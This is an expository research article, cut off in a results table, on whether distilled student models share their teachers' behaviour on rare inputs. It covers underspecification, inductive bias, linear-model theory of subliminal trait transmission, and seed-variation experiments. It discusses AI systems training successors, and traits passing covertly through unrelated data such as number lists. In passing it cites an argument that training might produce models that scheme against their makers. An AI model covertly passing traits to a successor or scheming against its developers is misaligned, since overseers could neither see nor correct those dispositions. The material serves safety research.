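# Do student models generalize like their teachers? Shared initialization, similar architecture and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

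## The question: what a finite set of prompts leaves open

Distillation is a machine learning technique for copying one model's behaviour into another. Engineers run an existing model, the teacher, on a collection of inputs, record its outputs, and train a second model, the student, to produce the same outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave an influential account of the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and called the collection of inputs a transfer set. Engineers usually distill a model because a small student can do most of what a large teacher does and costs less to run. But the transfer set is finite, and people then use the student on inputs outside it, where a close match in training does not determine what the student will do.

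The models are neural networks. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and its architecture is the design of that formula (its layers, their sizes and how they connect). The weights start as random numbers (the random initialization), and training changes them a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in this process, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so changing only the seed produces a different network. A language model is a network that takes a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers usually train it first on a very large amount of general text (pretraining) and then, more briefly, on examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning). The pretrained model, before fine-tuning, is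 called the base model.

A student can learn from more or less of what the teacher computes. With hard labels it receives only the teacher's answers, which for a language model means the text the teacher wrote. With soft labels it receives the teacher's full list of probabilities. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, explain the advantage with pictures: if the teacher gives several classes a high probability, the picture probably lies near a boundary between them, and the bare label would hide that. Engineers often flatten the probabilities further by dividing the teacher's internal scores s by a "temperature" τ:

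p_k = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

Raising τ from 1 to 4 changes the probabilities for scores of 4, 2 and 0 from about 87%, 12% and 2% to about 51%, 31% and 19%, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the answers it would not give. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use both kinds of label with language models. In their soft-label version, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities for each next token. The two models must therefore share at least part of their token vocabulary, whereas plain text can be used between any two language models.

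### From old model to successor

A developer may also want a student as a successor, a newer model that replaces the teacher and keeps its character. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published a constitution describing the values it wants Claude to have. Claude uses the document to write training data, including responses that fit those values, and Anthropic can train future versions of Claude on them. The company cautions that its models may not turn out as intended. The next step would be for an AI system to do the engineering too. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, interviewed 25 AI researchers and reports that leading companies increasingly prioritize making AI better at AI research. A system that designed its own successor might choose a new architecture and train it on its own outputs to try to pass on its dispositions.

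A disposition is what a model would do in a given kind of situation, whether or not that situation has arisen. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) gives a formal counterpart, the counterfactual output, which the model might have produced if given a different prompt. Because language models usually sample their tokens at random, a disposition is normally a probability of responding in a certain way rather than a fixed reply.

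Suppose the teacher is an assistant that looks after a company's computers. It deletes old log files when staff ask, but refuses if the logs bear on an open investigation. Requests it would refuse for this reason are rare, perhaps one in ten million, so a random sample of a million requests will most likely contain none. The developers collect such a sample, which includes thousands of requests to delete logs, and the teacher complies with all of those. They train a student until it gives the teacher's answer to all million requests. Both a student that makes the same exception and one that always deletes logs when asked would meet that standard.

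### The argument from underdetermination

The worry about such a student takes four steps.

1. Many different functions from prompts to responses fit any finite set of prompts and answers perfectly.
2. Functions that coincide on those prompts can differ on other prompts.
3. Situations rare enough to be missing from the set are among those other prompts.
4. So a perfect match on the set does not by itself show that the student has the teacher's dispositions for rare situations.

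The first two steps are mathematics, and a small example illustrates them. Suppose there are three data points, all at height 2, at x = −1, 0 and 1. The curve y = 2 + c(x³ − x) passes through all three for any number c, because x³ − x is zero at each of those x values. At x = 10, x³ − x equals 990, so the curve is at 2 if c = 0, at 11.9 if c = 0.01, and at −7.9 if c = −0.01. More data points would rule out these particular curves but leave others, since one can always add a term that is zero at every data point. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this inductive underdetermination, a term from the philosophy of science.

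Engineers face the same problem, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. A developer who checks only that kind of performance gets an arbitrary one of these models. The models may behave differently under distribution shift, when inputs differ from those used in training. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that this follows from the definition of the training objective, which measures error on inputs from the training distribution and so leaves performance on other inputs open. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) concludes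 that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely deployed general systems, because two networks with equal performance in training may compute their outputs in quite different ways.

The third step needs some care, because a situation can be missing from the prompts for two reasons. It may be foreign to the data or merely uncommon, and a larger sample helps only if it is uncommon. An open investigation is uncommon, and with a hundred million requests the developers would probably have caught several.

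Soft labels narrow the set of functions that fit the data, sometimes a great deal. If the teacher gives refusal a slightly higher probability whenever a request touches on evidence, a student trained on the probabilities has information that a student trained on the text lacks. But each label still describes the teacher's response to only one prompt. The argument also assumes that the student fits its data, which may not be true. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons a student may lack fidelity, meaning a close match to its teacher's outputs. The data may be insufficient to tell faithful students from unfaithful ones, which is a problem of identifiability, or training may fail to find a student that matches the teacher even on the distillation data, which is a problem of optimization. The four steps concern only identifiability.

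### The reply: similar learners extend their data in similar ways

The four steps don't establish how probable a divergent student is, and the reply starts from this gap. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes an argument for a different conclusion, that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme against their makers, but its example shows why counting fitting functions proves little. In four-digit addition there are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A training set of 992 solved problems leaves 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions that fit it perfectly. That number has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of the functions get most of the remaining sums wrong. If training picked among them at random, no network would ever learn to add, but networks do. The essay attributes the error in such counting arguments to the principle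 of indifference, the rule that all possible outcomes should get equal probability when there is no known reason to favour any.

A learner's inductive bias leads it to favour some functions over others. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines this bias as the assumptions that a learning algorithm uses to generalize from limited examples. Part of the bias may be a restriction, in that the architecture cannot express certain functions. The rest is a preference among the functions it can express. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that good generalization depends mainly on preferences, and his running example can be applied to the three points above. Suppose the learner fits a long polynomial, y = Σ_j w_j x^j, with a penalty Σ_j γ^j w_j², where γ is greater than 1, so that higher powers of x are penalized more heavily.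 Of all the curves through the three points, the flat line at 2 has the lowest penalty. Two learners with this penalty will both choose that line, so they will agree at x = 10 and at x = 1,000 because they share a preference as well as the three data points.

The strongest form of this reply is that teacher and student are both neural networks trained by much the same methods, so whatever leads one to extend its data in a certain way is likely to lead the other to do the same. The argument requires the two models to share this preference, but nobody has to know what it is.

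However, it needs more than the failure of the counting argument. The fact that networks learn to add shows that their inductive bias steers them away from nonsense, but not that it leaves only one possible function. Always deleting logs and deleting them except during investigations are both sensible policies, and a network might learn either. The essay lists among the unsolved questions which patterns from the training data will gain influence in different off-distribution situations.

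A shared preference for simple functions also does not guarantee that two learners will agree. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and a change of language can make a short description long. Wilson accordingly measures a function's complexity as the length of the shortest program for it given the architecture. Two architectures may therefore rank the same pair of functions differently, so that two learners choose different functions even though each chooses the simpler one by its own measure.

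The hardest problem for the reply is that teacher and student learned from different things. The teacher acquired its exception from its own training, perhaps from a document on the handling of evidence. The student has only the teacher's answers, none of which show the exception. According to the essay on counting arguments, networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change. A student with that bias, trained on thousands of examples of the teacher deleting things on request, would tend to go on deleting even when a request includes a sentence about an investigation. The shared bias would then lead the student away from the teacher's behaviour. It would help the student match the teacher if the exception were part of a broader pattern that the prompts do bring out, such as refusing to destroy many other kinds of evidence. So shared inductive bias best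 supports agreement when the teacher's behaviour is what a learner with that bias would infer from the answers it sees.

### What teacher and student might share

"Similar models" covers several relations, and the reply has a different strength for each.

Teacher and student are most closely related when they share a base model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank et al., 2026), for instance, the teacher is a pretrained model with an added instruction such as "You love cats", and the student is the same pretrained model after fine-tuning on the teacher's output. Two such models begin with nearly all their dispositions in common. If the base model already refuses to delete logs during an investigation, and fine-tuning does not disturb that refusal, the student may keep it without having learned it from the teacher.

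A shared random initialization is a much weaker connection. Teacher and student start with the same random weights, before either has learned anything, and may become very different during training.

Writers use "shared initialization" to mean that a student starts either from the teacher's initial random weights or from the same pretrained model. Stanton and colleagues use it in the first sense. Tang and colleagues use it when describing the theory that Cloud and colleagues proposed for subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) states the condition for the same effect as a shared base model. A reader who applies a result from one sense to the other may attribute an effect of pretraining to shared random weights. Tang and colleagues usefully separate "same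 model" into starting weights, order of the training data, body of text, size and architecture.

Two models that share only an architecture can express the same range of functions, and training them in the same way favours roughly the same ones in both. It is hard to say in advance how similar two architectures must be for this to hold approximately. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) treats inductive bias as a prior, a probability distribution over functions before any data are seen, and alters that bias by changing only the activation function, the small formula each unit of a network applies to its input.

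Models trained on the same data can come to agree even if their architectures differ. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) contains a theorem to this effect. Let q be the rule that gives the probability of each next token in a body of text. A learner that minimizes its expected error in predicting the text (its cross-entropy) recovers q if its architecture can express q, and otherwise recovers the nearest rule it can express. Different architectures trained on the same text therefore move towards q, as far as their capacity and training allow. This is encouraging for a successor, especially if its developers can reuse the text that gave the teacher its dispositions.

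The expectation in the theorem runs over contexts in proportion to how often they occur, however. A student s that departs from q pays

excess error = Σ_x P(x) · KL(q(·|x) ‖ s(·|x))

where P(x) is the frequency of context x and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. A context that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. Suppose that requests to delete logs under investigation make up one request in ten million, and that the teacher refuses them 99% of the time and the student 1%. The divergence on that choice is about 4.5, and its contribution to the average error is about 0.00000045. Training has next to no incentive to remove it.

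A successor with a new design cannot share all of these things. The weights of one network generally have no counterpart in a network with different layers, so the two cannot share a base model or a random initialization in any straightforward sense. The reply has to rely on the data and whatever resemblance remains between the architectures.

### What it means for them to agree

Two models can have the same average rates and still respond differently to individual requests. For example, if each refuses 2% of requests, but they refuse entirely different ones, their responses differ on 4% of requests.

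Agreement answer by answer is more demanding. A common measure is top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which both models give the same most likely answer. It needs careful interpretation, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%, even though neither copied the other.

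Agreement in rare cases can fail even when the other two kinds are nearly perfect. The student that always deletes logs matches the teacher on 99.99999% of requests but on none of those made during an investigation. Averaging over more ordinary requests would not reveal this. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish tests of average performance from contrastive evaluations, in which the tester changes one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. For the assistant, the tester would add a sentence about an open investigation to an ordinary request to delete logs, then give both versions to the teacher and the student, but would have to suspect already that investigations matter in order to write that sentence.

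## Theory: what shared starting weights and a shared architecture can guarantee

No one has a general formula for what a large neural network will do after training, but a standard approximation replaces the network with a model that is linear in its weights. For that simpler model, one can calculate how a student will respond to inputs outside its training prompts. The calculation also separates the effect of the starting weights from that of the architecture.

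### The student's answer on a new input

Let θ_0 be the student's starting weights and f_0 the function the network computes with them. If training moves the weights only a little, to θ, the output becomes approximately

f(x) = f_0(x) + J(x)(θ − θ_0)

where J(x) lists how fast the output at x changes as each weight changes. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that for small enough learning rates this approximation becomes exact as a network's layers grow infinitely wide.

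Suppose the student trains on prompts X until it matches the teacher's outputs there, f_T(X), with squared error as the measure of mismatch. The usual training method, gradient descent, moves the weights at each step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a linear model that direction is always a weighted sum of the lists J(x_i) for the prompts x_i, so the total change in the weights must have the form J(X)ᵀa for some set of numbers a. Now define the kernel K(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, which measures how much a training step on x′ shifts the output at x. Matching the teacher on the prompts requires K(X,X)a = f_T(X) − f_0(X). If K(X,X) is invertible, this has one solution, and the trained student computes

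f_S(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ [f_T(X) − f_0(X)]

The square brackets contain the corrections the student needed on the prompts, and the kernel terms determine how much of those corrections carries over to x. If the kernel is zero between x and every prompt, the student gives the same answer on x as it did before training.

Changing the starting weights changes the starting function f_0. If two students have the same kernel but their starting functions differ by d, then after training they differ at x by d(x) − K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ d(X). Training therefore removes only the part of the initial difference that kernel regression can predict from the values of d on the prompts X.

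Changing the architecture changes the kernel K, which determines how corrections extend to new inputs. In the limit of infinite width, every random initialization of an architecture has the same K, so two students that differ only in their initialization extend corrections in the same way. Their answers at x still vary around a common average because their starting functions f_0 differ. In a network of finite width, K also depends on the current weights, which pretraining has changed. Therefore, only a shared base model guarantees that two students begin fine-tuning with the same f_0 and the same K.

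What matters most for the reply is the gap between student and teacher. Write c = f_T − f_0 for the difference between the teacher and the student's starting function. With a shared base, c is whatever fine-tuning changed in the teacher. The gap at x after training is

f_T(x) − f_S(x) = c(x) − K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ c(X)

The gap between student and teacher at x is zero only if the kernel would predict the teacher's change at x from the teacher's changes on the prompts. Sharing a base and an architecture doesn't ensure this, because the teacher may have learned something about x that its answers to the prompts don't reflect.

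### An example with two weights

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Every prompt contains the feature x₁. The feature x₂ is rare, such as a mention of an open investigation in a request to delete logs, and is zero in all the prompts. The base model has weights (0, 0), and fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights to (1, 0.2).

A student that starts from the same base ends at (1, 0). Another student, which starts at (0, −0.9), ends at (1, −0.9). Both match the teacher on every prompt. On the rare input (0, 1), the teacher outputs 0.2. The first student outputs 0, an error of 0.2, and the second outputs −0.9, an error of 1.1.

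The same-base student is much closer, but both students learned only that w₁ should be 1. On the rare input, the same-base student kept the base's behaviour, which happened to be near the teacher's. A shared base alone does not pass on what the teacher learned during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had moved the teacher's second weight to 5, this student would still output 0 on the rare input and miss by 5.

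The architecture can cause an error by itself. Consider a student that computes v(x₁ + x₂) with a single weight v. It starts at v = 0, so its starting function is zero everywhere, the same as the base's. It fits the prompts with v = 1, but then outputs 1 on the rare input, an error of 0.8, because its kernel ties the two features together.

*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) contains the general form of the two-weight example. A linear student with starting weights w₀ that learns from the soft labels of a teacher with weights w* ends at

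w₀ + P_X(w* − w₀)

where P_X keeps only the part of a vector that lies in directions the prompts span. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, had proved the case w₀ = 0, along with a result that favours the reply: once there are at least as many prompts as weights, the student recovers the teacher exactly. In the example, the prompts (1, 0) and (1, 1) together would fix both weights, and the starting point would no longer matter.

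But their theorem assumes that the prompts come from a distribution with a density, so they vary in every direction. Prompts that never contain a certain feature violate this assumption. A million prompts with x₂ = 0 still span only one direction, so the student learns no more about w₂ from them than from one prompt.

A small student has a further limit, which *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* models by confining the student's weights to a subspace. Suppose a student has no w₂ and trains on the prompt (1, 1), where the teacher's output is 1.2. The student can match this only by setting w₁, its weight on the common feature, to 1.2. That gives the wrong output for (1, 0), because part of the teacher's 1.2 came from the rare feature, which is absent there.

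### One small step from a shared start

A theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved about trait transmission seems to offer more, since it holds whatever the inputs are. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, set out the derivation. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let the teacher then move by a small amount Δ_T. On any inputs X, its outputs now differ from the student's by about J(X)Δ_T. One step of gradient descent towards those outputs moves the student by

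Δ_S = η J(X)ᵀJ(X) Δ_T

where η is a small positive number. The inner product of the two movements, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, is

Δ_S · Δ_T = η |J(X)Δ_T|² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. The student moves at least partly along that change unless the change leaves the teacher's outputs on X the same.

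Suppose also that the teacher's movement was one small gradient descent step on some loss L_T, so that Δ_T = −ε∇L_T. The student's step then changes L_T by about −(Δ_S · Δ_T)/ε, which is zero or negative. The student therefore improves at the teacher's task, or does no worse, without training on it. This is how a student trained on lists of numbers might develop a preference for cats.

The derivation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. J(X) appears twice because it describes both how the teacher's weight change affects its outputs and how the student responds to the mismatch. If the two models start from different weights, these are two different matrices, and the inner product can have either sign.

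Even with a shared start, the theorem concerns the overall direction of movement and guarantees nothing about a particular input. Suppose the base is again (0, 0) and the teacher (1, 0.2), but the student trains on (1, 1), where the teacher outputs 1.2. That output doesn't show how much each feature contributes, so training raises both weights equally, to (0.6, 0.6). The student's distance from the teacher in weights falls from 1.02 to 0.57, and the inner product is positive, at 0.72. On the rare input (0, 1), however, the student outputs 0.6 where the teacher outputs 0.2, so its error there doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

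*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a guarantee for a single input, but only in an idealized case where the teacher took one step on that input alone. The student's change on that input is then the teacher's correction multiplied by a matrix of the form MMᵀ, which cannot reverse the correction's direction. In the example, if the teacher had learned only from (0, 1) and moved to (0, 0.2), a student trained on (1, 1) would have ended at (0.1, 0.1) and halved its error on the rare input. A real teacher learns from many inputs, and what it learned from the others can outweigh this effect.

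One can also ask how much of the teacher's change a given set of prompts exposes. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, estimate the recoverable part as

Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹J Δ_T

where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. They then divide its effect on the hidden behaviour by the effect of the full change, and call the ratio χ. With λ set to zero, prompts that contain only the first feature give χ = 0 for the rare input above. The prompt (1, 1) gives χ = 3, which means that the student moves three times too far.

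Zhang and Chen tested the measure with teachers that had learned to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, and students that saw only the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. Each student had its teacher's architecture and started from the same trained network. For convolutional networks (a common design for images), χ was near zero and the students picked up almost none of their teachers' confusion. For a narrow fully connected network, χ was 0.11 and the students picked up 41% of it. For a quantum neural network, χ was 0.73 and they picked up 95%. So even a student that starts with its teacher's weights and architecture may pick up almost none of the confusion, depending on whether the architecture uses the same weights for the visible and hidden tasks.

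Shared starting weights are sufficient for the theorem, but traits can also pass between models that don't share them. Brockers and colleagues found transmission between small networks that shared only their output layers, and Tang and colleagues found it between language models that differed in starting weights and architecture.

### Two draws from one distribution

The reply can also take a probabilistic form. Training involves random choices, so one can treat each run as a draw from a distribution over functions. If a run gives answer k on input x with probability p_k, two independent runs agree on x with probability

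Σ_k p_k²

If the two possible answers have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) derives the formula and states its two conditions, that the draws are independent given the input and that they come from the same distribution.

High agreement therefore requires nearly every run to give the same answer. If the runs split evenly between two answers, two runs agree only half the time. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the runs are collectively calibrated, so that an answer given by 90% of them is right 90% of the time, then two runs disagree with each other, on average, as often as each is wrong. For example, when 90% of calibrated runs give one answer and 10% give the other, a random run is right with probability 0.9 ×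 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is also the probability that two runs agree.

The theorem also covers unfamiliar inputs if calibration holds on them. Kirsch and Gal object that checking this requires the correct answers. They also found that calibration deteriorates where models disagree more, so the equality is least dependable on those inputs, where it would be most useful.

A more basic problem is that a teacher and a student don't usually come from the same distribution. They would in an idealized case where a random process picks the teacher from a distribution P over functions, then picks the student from P restricted to functions that match the teacher on the prompts. Given the teacher's answers to those prompts, the two models are independent draws from the same distribution, so the squared-probability formula applies.

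A real teacher, however, comes from P restricted by its own training data. If training on the teacher's data gives answer k with probability p_k, and training on the teacher's answers gives it with probability q_k, the two models agree with probability Σ_k p_k q_k. If the first procedure produces a refusal to delete the logs 90% of the time and the second does so 10% of the time, agreement is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Making both procedures more consistent lowers agreement further, to about 0.02 at 99% and 1%. Repeating one procedure with new seeds shows how much its results vary, but not how far p is from q.

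### The preference for simple functions

The probabilities p_k depend on the learner's inductive bias, and a line of work on random weights tries to say what that bias is. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) studies the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and simple functions get far more than their share. For maps of this kind the theory gives an upper bound on the probability that random weights produce a function f,

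P(f) ≤ 2^(−aC(f) − b)

where C(f) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants for the map. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) notes a gap in the argument. It implies that if a map is strongly biased, the bias is towards simplicity, but it does not explain why neural networks are biased in the first place.

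Experiments fill part of this gap. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews findings that networks with random weights are exponentially biased towards compressible functions, and that this holds, to a first approximation, for many ways of choosing the weights. Training appears to preserve this bias. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard (2020) compared how often training produces a function with the probability that random weights produce it, given that they fit the training data. The two correlated very well across a range of architectures and datasets, with smaller differences due to settings such as batch size and learning rate.

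Lee and colleagues add that, in the wide-network limit, gradient descent does not in general sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. This doesn't undermine the reply, because two training runs can sample from the same distribution even if it isn't a posterior. On the whole, this work supports the claim that networks with the same architecture generalize from their training data in similar ways even when they start from different random weights.

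This work also gives a rough idea of how strongly a shared bias might count against the teacher's exception. The 2019 paper finds that random networks favour low-entropy functions, which give almost all inputs the same answer. A policy of always deleting logs on request has the lowest possible entropy. Adding an exception for open investigations raises the entropy slightly and lengthens the description. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to describe and a = 1, the upper bound on the policy's probability falls by a factor of about a million. The true ratio of the probabilities could be different, since this compares only upper bounds. But if the bias is nearly that strong, several students might agree closely with one another and all be wrong about the teacher.

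### Regular deviations from the teacher

So far we have assumed that the student matches its teacher on the prompts, but in practice it often doesn't. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) found in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* that the mismatches follow a pattern.

Their theory concerns linear regression by gradient descent, which learns the dominant patterns in the data first. If a pattern has strength λ (an eigenvalue, in the mathematics), a teacher that trains for time T learns a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of it. A student that then trains on the teacher's outputs for time t learns only a fraction of what the teacher learned:

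(1 − e^(−λt)) × (1 − e^(−λT))

After 5 units of training time, the teacher and student have each learned about 99% of a pattern of strength 1. The teacher has learned 39% of a pattern of strength 0.1, and the student 15%. The paper proves that whenever the two have learned a stronger pattern equally well, the student has learned less of a weaker one than the teacher. This deviation occurs even though both models start from zero, have the same architecture and train on the same inputs. The student would catch up if it trained indefinitely, but engineers usually stop training earlier.

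Nagarajan and colleagues connect this to a pattern in most of their more than 20 image and text experiments, in which students exaggerated their teachers' confidence levels. On images, where the teacher's confidence was low, the student's tended to be even lower. On text, students were more often overconfident where the teacher's confidence was already high. This happened even when teacher and student had the same architecture, although the pattern did not hold in four experiments that paired text models of different sizes.

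In one experiment, the researchers gave random wrong labels to 20% of the pictures in a training set. The teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels, and the student had even less. The student also classified new pictures more accurately than its teacher, 72.7% against 69.8%. Weakening weak patterns is useful when they are errors, but a genuine exception that appears in only a few prompts is also a weak pattern and would tend to be weakened too. A few examples of refusals during investigations might therefore not be enough to pass the exception on at full strength.

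### Where real networks depart from the linear picture

Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation closely predicted the training of several networks of practical size, including a type used for image recognition. But the approximation keeps the kernel fixed. A very wide network can fit its data while each weight barely moves, and critics the paper cites argue that this makes the theory too simple for realistic networks. When a network learns new internal features, the kernel changes, so the architecture no longer supplies one fixed rule for extending corrections to other inputs. A real network's training loss may also have separate basins that lead different starting points to different functions, whereas a linear model trained with squared error has a single connected set of best solutions.

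The one-step theorem loses its guarantee as training continues, because the student soon leaves the shared starting point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured how much alignment remains in a small network that learned to recognize digits from seemingly unrelated outputs. The student's steps pointed in a helpful direction about 78% of the time, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Even so, removing the helpful component from each step reduced accuracy from 55% to 10%, which is chance.

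Zhang and Chen found that as the teacher moved further from its starting weights, students at first learned more, because there was more to learn, and then less, because the linear approximation failed. Brockers and colleagues saw transmission collapse in networks with very large internal representations, even though teacher and student had started with identical weights. They attribute this mainly to noise in training, which rotated the student's output layer away from the teacher's.

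The derivation also does not cover the choice of training algorithm. Adam, a widely used method, rescales the step for each weight separately, so the inner product is no longer a squared length and can be negative. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that Adam transmitted the trait in three language models, while plain gradient descent did not, although it fitted the teacher's data about as well. One would expect the reverse from the derivation. Tang and colleagues, working with base models, found that transmission does not require an adaptive method such as Adam. These results are hard to reconcile with any simple rule about which algorithms transmit traits.

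## Retraining experiments: same architecture and data, different seed

Theory gives no figure for how often two training runs arrive at the same function, but researchers can measure it. They train the same architecture on the same data many times, changing only the seed, and test the resulting models on inputs unlike the training data. If architecture and data alone determined behaviour on such inputs, the models would all behave alike. Retraining makes similar behaviour more likely than distillation does in one respect, since every run learns from the original data, including any document that taught the teacher its exceptions. It also makes similar behaviour less likely in another respect, because no run sees another's outputs, and soft labels may carry information about the particular run that produced them.

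### Early results with language and vision models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. On new examples similar to the training data, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

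McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences where common shortcuts fail, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. A model that relies on this shortcut will conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. The copies' accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, even though they shared a base model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among the same 100 models, those that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lie in separate basins of the training loss.

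The same experiment gives the reply some support. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six categories of test sentence. In three of the five, the shortcuts happen to give the right answer, and every copy did well. In the other two, the shortcuts give the wrong answer, and no copy scored above 24%. A shared bias produced agreement there by leading all the copies into the same mistake. However, accuracy on one type of sentence within a "consistent" category ranged from 14% to 70% across copies, which the category average hid.

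Image networks can have nearly the same average accuracy and still disagree on many individual pictures, so comparing only averages can make them look interchangeable. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, with different seeds. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings, the average accuracy was 25.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points across copies. Yet two copies gave different answers to 51% of the pictures, compared with 16% on ordinary test pictures.

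The same figures also show that the two networks share a good deal of bias. Each was right on about 26% of the pictures, so they could have agreed on the right answer for at most that many. They agreed on 49%, so they made the same mistake on at least 23%. Independent wrong guesses among hundreds of categories would seldom match.

How much accuracy varied between copies also depended on the type of shift. It varied by only 0.3 points when the researchers brightened the ordinary pictures, but by 2.4 points when they pixelated them.

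### 278 runs with nearly the same loss

The BERT copies shared their pretraining, but Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated the pretraining for each model, which is feasible only with small models. They trained 278 six-layer transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on statements about 5,175 cities, varying only the seed. The statements identified cities by code rather than name and gave relations such as the distance between two cities, so a network could learn the map only from these relations.

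Each network then learned a new task by fine-tuning. Given four cities, it had to find the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities lay in the Americas or all four lay elsewhere. The shifted test mixed cities from the two regions. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct, so random guessing scores about 0.06 and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10.

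The final pretraining losses (average prediction errors) all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the shifted test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only three networks reached 0.40, while 216 stayed at or below 0.205, which Yang and Park treat as no real generalization across the regions. Lower loss correlated only weakly with higher accuracy (r = −0.41, about 17% of the variance). Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that scored 0.30 or more. Performance on familiar examples was also a poor predictor. The median network scored 0.89 on them, and networks that never generalized fitted the task as well as those that did.

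To check whether small differences in loss explained the variation, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the networks from the point where each had reached the same loss. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. It correlated strongly (r = 0.84) with the results from the end of pretraining, so the differences between the networks were already present when they reached that loss.

The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining run. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each, the pretraining run accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy. Networks near the 0.205 threshold were the exception, and one of them scored from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the fine-tuning seed. If pretraining left BERT nearly balanced between two ways of handling swapped sentences, that may be why its fine-tuning seed mattered so much for them.

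If success means scoring above 0.205, 62 of the 278 networks succeed. As a rough estimate of agreement, two networks drawn independently have the same outcome with probability 0.78² + 0.22², or about 65%. In nearly all of these matches, both networks fail, and they may still give different wrong angles.

### Copying a good run's outputs

Yang and Park also used these networks to test distillation. The teacher was one of the three best networks, and the students were networks that had failed the shifted test. Each student started from its own pretrained weights. In one arm, the student learned from the teacher's soft labels on ordinary pretraining text. In the other, training moved the student's fifth-layer activations closer to the teacher's. Students in both arms then learned the angle task.

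| Student | Top-1 agreement with teacher, before and after copying outputs | Shifted test, no copying | Shifted test, outputs copied | Shifted test, representation copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weak network | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.280 |
| Second weak network | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.271 |
| Network that never saw the two regions related | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.320 |

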